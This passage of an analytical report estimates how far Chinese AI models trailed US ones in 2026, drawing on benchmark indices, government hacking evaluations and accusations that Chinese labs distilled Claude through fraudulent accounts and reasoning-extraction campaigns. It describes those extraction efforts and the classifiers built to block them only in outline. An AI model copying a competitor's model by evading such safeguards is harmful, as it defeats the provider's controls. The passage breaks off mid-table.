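The Chinese limits were harsher in 2026, but OpenAI's pause shows that an American company can impose equally harsh ones. Anthropic's restriction in April removed one expensive use of a subscription but left the subscription on sale. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud refused customers who wanted to buy an ordinary plan, and Moonshot refused all new consumers.

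The problems have lasted long enough to make a shortage a somewhat better explanation than launch surges alone, which would fade between models. Moonshot had capacity problems after three launches in a row, in January, July and October. Zhipu capped sales in January, was still issuing refunds in April and still charged triple at peak times in July. But both companies kept gaining users and releasing more demanding models, so there may have been several short shortages rather than one long one. Peak rates and weekly allowances may also outlast the shortage that prompted them, because they help control costs.

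The two countries differ most in how fast a lab can add capacity. Chip supply limits American labs too. Caixin identifies TSMC's factories as the main bottleneck for data centres worldwide, and three new plants for advanced chips are due to start production only in 2027 and 2028. But an American lab can bid for Nvidia's best new chips, while a Chinese lab has to rely on indirect routes, weaker chips and Huawei's much smaller output. Graylin and colleagues add that Huawei's approach of linking many weaker chips works better for training than for lowering the cost of each token served.

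Export controls therefore probably didn't cause the surges at Moonshot and Zhipu, but they made it harder for the labs to respond. In July, Moonshot could still look for extra chips in foreign data centres, but the November rule has since made that harder. If Moonshot's next big launch fills its clusters again, the time it takes to reopen will be a better measure of the controls' effect than the fact that it paused.

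## How far behind US models are Chinese models?

A chip shortage may lead to late releases, rationed access and a longer capability lag, which is the time between a US model reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model reaching it. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about one to ten months, depending mostly on which abilities people test and how.

### From scores to months

Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) produce scores, which must be converted into a lag in months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 157.3 points and Claude Fable 5, the leading US model when K3 came out, 162.5. The dates when US models set records just below and just above K3's score give a range for the lag. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 156.2 on February 5, 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 on March 5. K3 came out on July 16, so it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

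The other common method is to fit a straight line to the US records, which have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The line reaches K3's score around February 10, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. scaling01 prefers trend lines because models come out at irregular intervals, but notes that a line hides any sudden change of pace.

The estimated lag also depends on how ties are treated, because scores have margins of error. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the scoring. By that rule, the average lag was four months. It would be six months if the open model had to have the higher actual score.

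These lags all measure how long ago US models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. Estimating how long Chinese labs will take to match today's best US model requires a forecast. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, and scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, eleven months later. The forecast used a preliminary score for K3 that was almost two points too low, so it may be too pessimistic about China.

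### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, made the best-known official estimate. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April using item response theory, a method for scoring exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

P = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

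A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, P / (1 − P), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI estimated them from 35 models' results on the tasks in 16 benchmarks. It looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results at once. This lets it compare models that took different tests, provided the tests overlap enough.

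CAISI reports ability in points, with 200 points tripling the odds. V4-Pro got 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, got 1,260. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 triplings, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times V4-Pro's odds on any given task. (CAISI later described the scale as 400 points for tenfold odds, which would make it fourteen times.)

| V4-Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
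|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same difference in ability produces a gap of 48 percentage points on a hard test and nine on an easy one, which is a good reason not to compare models by their raw scores on easy tests.

V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. CAISI estimates a lag of about eight months, based on both this comparison and its trend lines. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4-Pro was about level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then only two months old.

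### Did CAISI choose its tests fairly?

CAISI's results on individual benchmarks explain most of the disagreement with DeepSeek.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
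| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests, average | 98% | 94% | 96% |

Nearly all of the lag comes from the hacking benchmark, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On the other six benchmarks, V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by four points on average, and it beats Opus 4.6 on four of them. Those first three benchmarks carry half the weight among the nine because CAISI weights five subject areas equally, and two of those areas contain only one benchmark each.

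They are also the hardest results for outsiders to check. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used are not public either, and it estimated V4-Pro's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about six points below the official ones. CAISI says it averages the tasks differently. The difference lowered the US models' scores, so it doesn't look like a bias against DeepSeek.

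Critics can also point out that CAISI is part of a government that restricts China's access to chips. When CAISI published an evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "The report is clear that American AI dominates", according to NIST, which houses CAISI.

CAISI denies cherry-picking its benchmarks and says it committed to them in advance, rather than selecting them based on the results. This rules out one kind of bias, but a list fixed in advance can still favour one side, for example by giving a fifth of the weight to hacking. However, stronger and weaker models can score similarly on easy tests, so the lag should show up mainly on harder ones, whether or not CAISI chose fairly.

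Epoch AI's independent index supports CAISI's estimate that V4-Pro was eight months behind. The model scored 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150.0, which puts it 8.5 to 10.4 months behind. But Epoch AI rates two other Chinese models from the same month slightly higher, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 at 150.9 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.0. K2.6's score puts China five to six months behind. The margins of error overlap, but CAISI's estimate is probably right for V4-Pro and somewhat too long for China as a whole.

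CAISI's next estimate of the gap was shorter. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June model, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Zhipu had supplied, which suggests that it was not biased against the model. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt. On PortBench, though, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4-Pro and below the 61% scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

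### Kimi K3 and the hacking tests

Governments test AI models' hacking ability because it is dangerous, but the tests are also a useful measure of capability, since an attack either works or fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. GLM-5.2 matched US models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

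Both models did worse on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a US model almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when new. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. It also can't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't carry out a long plan.

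The UK and US governments jointly tested K3, the stronger Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same network and ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
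| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wants | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The US score on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models did so in six and seven.

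The institutes didn't convert K3's results into a lag in months. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model before it released the weights, and K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. GPT-5.5, which is almost three months older than K3, had scored 41% on ExploitBench in an earlier CAISI test. K3 was therefore probably at least three months behind in this skill, although the two sets of results may not be exactly comparable.

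In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. In September, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

### Why the estimates disagree

Two well-known figures make the gap look much smaller. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3. Raschka used the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. Stanford University's *AI Index* (2026) reported a 2.7% gap on a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers.

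| Source | Period | Models | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best US | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Same index | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter rule |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five subject areas, some private tests | 8 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four subject areas, some private tests | 6 months, or 4 for hacking |
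| AISI | July 2026 | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking tasks | Far behind, no figure in months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |
| Stanford | 2026 | Best Chinese and best US | Users' votes | 2.7% |

Much of the disagreement remains even when everyone measures the same model. The next table gives lags at release, in months. The Artificial Analysis figures for V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the one for K3 comes from scaling01.

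| Measure | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch AI's index | 8.5 to 10.4 | 6.9 to 8.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| CAISI, overall | 8 | 6 | none |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 | none |

One reason is the mix of tasks. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and these are the areas where Chinese labs have been improving fastest. K3 ranked third on that index and first on a leaderboard for building web pages, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. It also beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported. But scaling01 points out that Moonshot's list had no hacking or long-document tests and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

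The measured gap also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models trail by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives nearly the same result from mid-2024 onwards. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because labs can train their models on similar tasks or let the questions slip into their training data.

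The difference between public and private tests may be smaller than it appears. To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform worse. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have inflated US scores on it. But CAISI avoids the hosting problem by running the models itself, and it still found V4-Pro much weaker on the private tests than on the ones DeepSeek reported.

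Several people who rated K3 highly also suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to benchmarks. Clark thought its brittleness hinted at this in *Import AI 465*. He co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the blogger thezvi reached a similar conclusion in *On Kimi K3* and guessed that K3 was really about six months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own selection of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because they think Anthropic has better software around the model.

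Users' votes measure whether an answer is pleasant and seems right, but many voters can't tell whether a long proof or program is correct. Percentage gaps on leaderboards based on these votes also mean little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the top score is about 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and on the usual scale users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes.

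Estimates for open-weight models can also miss the best Chinese model, because Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed, including Qwen3-Max. This rarely changes the lag by more than a month or two, since most leading Chinese models are open.

All of these measures leave out cost, on which Chinese models do much better. At list prices, a full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack, and prices include profit margins, so these figures don't measure compute efficiency. But a customer with an easy task may reasonably care more about price than about an eight-month lag.

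The private tests and Epoch AI's broad index are the most useful evidence on whether Chinese labs have caught up at the frontier. They suggest that the best Chinese models trailed US models by about five to eight months for most of 2026. The estimates of a shorter gap are better evidence about everyday coding and office tasks.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Epoch AI's scores allow the same calculation for earlier Chinese models that set a national record.

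| Model | Released | Score | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

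The lag grew during 2025 and shrank in the first half of 2026, but K3 was no closer to the frontier than R1 had been. Whether China seems to be catching up therefore depends on the starting point.

The lag is also smallest on the day a record-setting Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day every day until another Chinese model beats the record. On July 15, the day before K3 came out, the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, which was seven to eight months behind. K3 cut the lag to about five months. Epoch AI's seven-month average avoids this problem by measuring the lag on every day, but it only includes models up to December 2025.

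Other measures point in different directions:

- CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between April and June 2026, but this compares only two models.
- AISI found a lag in hacking of six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025, and four to seven for those from spring 2026. Epoch AI's six to seven months in October doesn't continue the decline, though it used a different test.
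- Epoch AI's average for open-weight models rose from three months in 2023 to 2025 to four in early 2026. *How far behind are open models* also finds that the lag has grown since R1, on both public and private tests.
- On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag fell from almost ten months for DeepSeek-V3 to less than two for K3. Raschka's three months in December is higher, but K3.1 Pro had been out since October, so some of the increase may just be the model getting older.

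Cloutier and colleagues describe a much stronger trend, in which open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. An open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents. But they also report that it took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out only weeks after Opus 4.5 and did better on their tests. If the era of agents is dated from GPT-5.2 instead, the time fell by less than a third. Three eras are also too few to establish a rule.

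Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 10% to 15% over the year to spring 2026, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported around 3% in October. These figures probably reflect real progress, but a small percentage gap can mean a long lag. K3 scored only 3% below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, even though it was about five months behind.

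Each month of lag also represents more progress than it used to. The leading score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and has risen by about 14 a year since, so a five-month lag has grown from 2.5 points to almost 6. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model five months behind can handle tasks only about 40% as long as those the leading model can handle.

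The lag may grow again in 2027. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. No model had yet shown such an increase.

### What about models that nobody has released?

Public tests compare release dates, but a lab's best model may have been finished months earlier. If "delay" means the time between finishing a model and releasing it, then

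lag in development = lag at release + US delay − Chinese delay

If the US models that K3 matched were held for four months before release and K3 was held for one, K3's lag would be about eight months instead of five. The lag would still be about five months if they were all held equally long.

US labs sometimes release models months after training them. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They also estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos Preview's training and the release of Fable 5, a public model of similar strength. Chinese delays are mostly unknown. scaling01 thinks US labs test more thoroughly for safety, which might add about a month to the lag. But Chinese labs hold back models too, and Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was presumably close to finished when it missed its November date.

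Mythos Preview didn't affect K3's measured lag, because K3 wasn't good enough to match it, but it will matter for the next Chinese models. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161. The first public model at that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on April 23, 2026, but Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview since February 24. If a Chinese model reaches 161, its lag will be two months longer when measured from the February date.

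The gap also appears to shrink when US labs wait longer to release their best models, even if Chinese labs haven't sped up. In July 2026, scaling01 wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably finished stronger models than the ones K3 was competing with. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, which makes this more plausible but doesn't establish that they were ready in July.

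## Could something other than compute explain the evidence?

A lag of several months fits a compute shortage, but Chinese labs differ from American ones in other ways. They have less capital and less high-quality training data, they started later, the country's researchers are spread across many companies, and some labs apparently train on the outputs of US models. Each of these could leave a lab behind even if it had all the chips it wanted. Distinguishing them from a compute shortage requires looking for effects that only one of the causes would produce.

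### Money, data, talent and a late start

If money were the main limit, the richest companies wouldn't be short of chips, and startups would stop being short once they had raised enough. The best evidence against this is that Chinese companies have had money they couldn't turn into chips. Liang didn't expect to be able to spend DeepSeek's new capital within half a year, and Tencent complained of a severe shortage within months of holding 147 billion yuan in net cash. There is also a large gap in spending, which could look like the main cause to someone unaware of export controls. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about six times the $104 billion that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could spend together. This isn't far from the estimated eightfold gap in compute. Capital would probably become the main limit for startups if chips were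 easier to buy.

A shortage of labelled data should hurt models most on tasks that people have to judge, such as legal advice or writing. It should hurt less when a computer can check the answers, because a lab can then use reinforcement learning without paying experts to grade each attempt. But Chinese models also trail on hard tasks that a computer can check. V4-Pro did worst on hacking challenges, abstract puzzles and rewriting programs, and K3 scored below a seven-month-old US model on FrontierMath. A shortage of compute for reinforcement learning explains this better than a shortage of labels, although such training also needs many good tasks, which take skilled people to write. If annotation is the main problem, the lag should shrink by mid-2027 without any new chips, since Liang expected Chinese labs to handle annotation fairly well by then.

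China doesn't seem to lack researchers. In a sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI research conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Researchers who publish papers can't necessarily build a frontier model, but Liang also said, in The Lowdown's translation, that the talent shortage had greatly eased.

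Having too many labs could hold China back by dividing its talent, but it probably does more harm by dividing its chips, because a small team can design a large model but needs a large cluster to train it quickly. If talent were the main problem, the largest teams should have the best models, but Moonshot had China's best in July 2026 with about 300 employees. To the extent that the harm comes from dividing chips, having too many labs is a compute problem.

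The lag grew during 2025 and began to shrink only in 2026. If a late start were the cause, the lag should have shrunk steadily, because a late start should matter less as time passes. A compute shortage that got worse as reinforcement learning became more demanding would explain the growth better, although the later fall fits a late start.

### The distillation evidence

Accusations of distillation go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to the law and policy site Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16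 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

In September, Anthropic published much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accuses seven Chinese labs and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are those totals divided by the number of days.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
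|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges. The other two labs are SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which Anthropic says ran a resale service through a shell company. The rise from 16 million doesn't show how fast distillation grew, because the two reports cover different labs and periods. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting distillation.

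Anthropic's records are good evidence that somebody sent these requests, but outsiders have to trust its judgment about who sent them. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and US AI companies have been pressing policymakers to make copying harder. Anthropic says that it has high confidence in its attributions and that some labs used Claude to build their distillation software, which would have given it an unusually good view of how they used the answers.

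According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot more likely did this to collect the answers as training data than to save chips, because it forwarded too few requests to save much compute. In the ten-day period that Anthropic describes, it forwarded almost 300,000, or about 210,000 a week. One heavy user of Zhipu's cheapest coding plan can trigger 6,000 to 12,000 model calls a week, so the forwarded requests were equivalent to the load from a few dozen such users.

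Other accusations against Moonshot are less detailed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract the reasoning that its models normally hide. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

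*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios had already accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. CyberScoop noted that he didn't explain how the government knew. Anthropic's September report supports the charge of distillation but gives little support to the claim that the model was Fable. It says that only one distillation case involved Fable or a similar model, and the only lab it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up because of the safeguards.

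China's Commerce Ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, former head of a SenseTime research institute, calling Anthropic's charges against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian also pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is generally a legitimate method, but it objects to copying a competitor's model without permission and through fake accounts, which Tian's point doesn't address.

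Copying Claude has since become harder. Anthropic now shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and it uses classifiers, models trained to recognize suspicious requests, to block attempts to extract the full reasoning. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. Distillers can also switch to less protected models.

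It is harder to establish how much the copying helped than how much copying took place. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained a student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, and that it scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, compared with 71.8% when trained on only summaries of the reasoning. The difference measures the value of seeing the full reasoning. Measuring the value of distillation as a whole would also require the student's score without any data from Claude.

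Most of the exchanges in the largest campaign probably came too late to improve Qwen3.7-Max. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but the 151 million exchanges it counted took place between May and July, and Qwen3.7-Max came out in May.

### Why distillation can help a lab and still keep it behind

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February post, calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". A lab that has money but can't buy enough chips can pay for answers from a model that runs on someone else's chips.

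Generating the answers takes fairly little compute. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Each token takes about two FLOP per active parameter to generate. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's size, but if it has 100 billion active parameters, about as many as K3, the answers would take 3 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or only 2% to 5% of the estimated training compute of Qwen3-Max.

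Alibaba could have generated that much text with its own models, but the text wouldn't have been as good. Claude's answers reflect experiments and reinforcement learning that Anthropic had already run. Distillation saves the most compute by letting a lab that trains on those answers skip some of that work.

But a lab can't start copying a model until it has access to that model. Suppose a lab takes a month to collect answers from a new US model, two months to train on them, and a month to test and release the result. Its model will come out four months after the original. More chips could shorten the training but would do little to speed up the other steps. A lab that relied entirely on copying might therefore trail by about as much as K3 did, even with plenty of chips.

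This minimum lag applies only to abilities that the lab gets by copying. Interconnects points out that a model trained on another model's outputs sometimes overtakes it, as when Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was ahead of its larger Opus, partly thanks to distillation. Distillation also gives only limited help with reinforcement learning, because most of the compute goes into generating the model's own attempts, and another company's model can't do that. Chan likewise says that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese labs' progress.

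K3's weak hacking scores may be a sign of distillation. The Decoder suggests that K3 learned general skills from Claude but little hacking, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, leaving few such answers to copy. This is plausible, but Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities even from exchanges that contain little about them. K3 also trailed on very hard mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block.

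Distillation may itself result from the compute shortage, in which case it isn't entirely a rival explanation. According to Interconnects, Chinese labs probably innovate in distillation because their access to GPUs is limited. But Alibaba can afford far more chips than Moonshot, and it had more than six times as many exchanges with Claude over the same three months. A shortage is therefore unlikely to be the only motive, since copying a better model saves any lab time and money.

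### Do labs with more chips have better models?

If compute were all that mattered, the labs with the most chips would have the best models. The table shows four Chinese labs in spring 2026, with their scores on Epoch AI's index. Only DeepSeek's compute entry is a chip count, and the others are rough indications of what each company could afford.

| Lab | Resources | Best model that spring | Score |
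|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over $53 billion for AI over three years | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 |
| Moonshot | $500 million raised in late 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 |
| Zhipu | $216 million spent on research compute in the year to June 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 |
| DeepSeek | About 20,000 H-series chips, most of them new | V4-Pro | 149.2 |

Alibaba, the richest company, was ahead, but its model came out a month after the others. At release, Alibaba and Moonshot had about the same lag, five to six months. Moonshot took the lead in July with K3. Of the seven Chinese models that set national records on the index between January 2025 and July 2026, Moonshot made four, Alibaba two and DeepSeek one. ByteDance and Tencent made none, although both can afford far more chips than Moonshot.

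This counts against the idea that chips alone decide which lab leads. It is weaker evidence on whether compute constrains a lab, because a company can't use all its compute for research. Justin Lin said that serving customers took most of Qwen's resources. Moonshot may also have had better access to training chips than its size suggests. It rented computing abroad, and Kratsios alleged that it had used Nvidia's GB300s, according to The Decoder.

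There are also too few labs for a statistical test. Four labs can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking by chips and a ranking by models would match exactly about 4% of the time even if the two were unrelated. If one pair were swapped, that level of agreement could easily occur by chance.

Some American companies are stronger examples of the same point. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 each took far more compute than DeepSeek's V3 without clearly beating it. Moonshot says K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, it was ahead of the best public models from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

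However, much of that money pays for capacity that other companies use, such as OpenAI, which has relied on Microsoft's data centres. Moonshot also chose the benchmarks behind its claim. Even so, a company can have plenty of chips and still build a mediocre model, because it also needs good researchers, data and management. This is consistent with the view that Moonshot would do better with more chips.

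Comparing a lab with itself before and after its chip supply changes would be more informative than comparing two different companies, because the lab's staff, data and habits would stay roughly the same.

### If compute matters so much, why hasn't the lag grown?

The best sceptical argument is that the compute gap has widened while the lag hasn't. A simple model shows what should have happened. Let r be the ratio of US to Chinese effective compute, and suppose that both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. China reaches today's US level once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of r, so

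lag in years = log r / log g

China's share of the world's compute seems to have roughly halved, which would have raised the American advantage in chips from about fourfold to eightfold. If we assume equal efficiency on both sides and tenfold growth a year, China's lag should have grown from about seven months to eleven. Instead it fell from about seven months for K2 Thinking in November 2025 to about five for K3 in July 2026.

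By the same formula, a lag of five months implies a ratio of only 2.6. If the advantage in chips is eight, something is making up for a factor of about three. Slower growth would make this discrepancy larger, while 30-fold growth would remove nearly half of it, since the predicted lag would then be about seven months. There are five main possible explanations for the discrepancy.

The effects of the controls may be delayed. A lab that released a model in July 2026 had trained it on chips acquired earlier, when the American advantage was perhaps fourfold rather than eightfold. That alone would reduce the missing factor from three to about 1.6. If this is the explanation, the lag should grow in 2027 even without the November rule. Chan, by contrast, thinks the controls slow Chinese labs in the near term but may speed up the development of Chinese chips later, so their effect should weaken.

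Renting chips overseas explains well why the export controls did less harm than their designers intended. It doesn't directly explain the missing factor, because the estimates of China's share already include chips abroad. But the leading labs may have had a disproportionate share of those chips. The lag depends on the best Chinese model, and a national average could badly understate how much compute Moonshot had for K3.

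Copying may also help keep the lag steady while the chip gap grows. Chinese labs can use published methods and train on US models' answers, without repeating all the failed experiments that US labs spent compute on. If so, the sceptics are partly right, because compute matters less to a follower than to a lab trying to lead.

The lag may also be longer than it appears on the usual benchmarks. On private tests, open-weight models trailed by eight to ten months. A nine-month lag implies a ratio of 5.6, which would leave a missing factor of only about 1.4. This is a strong reply about the size of the lag but a weaker one about its trend, because the private tests cover too few Chinese models to show whether the lag has grown with the chip gap.

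The compute estimates come from different researchers and dates, so part of the apparent fall in China's share may be an error. If US labs used most of their new chips to serve customers, the gap in compute for training and research may also have grown much less than the gap in total chips.

The sceptics are right that national chip totals have been a poor guide to the lag. But more chips might still have helped Chinese labs substantially, because a lab can gain from extra compute and from copying at the same time. We could distinguish the effects of compute and copying if Chinese labs suddenly lost access to one of them, and in late 2026 they began to lose access to both.

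### The November rule as a natural experiment

The November rule on remote access looks like a natural experiment, an event that changes one possible cause while leaving the others roughly alone. It reduces the compute that some Chinese labs can use, but it doesn't directly change their researchers, their data or the date they started. If those labs fall further behind afterwards, these other causes are unlikely to be responsible.

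| If the main cause of the lag is | In 2027 the lag should | Labs most affected |
|---|---|---|
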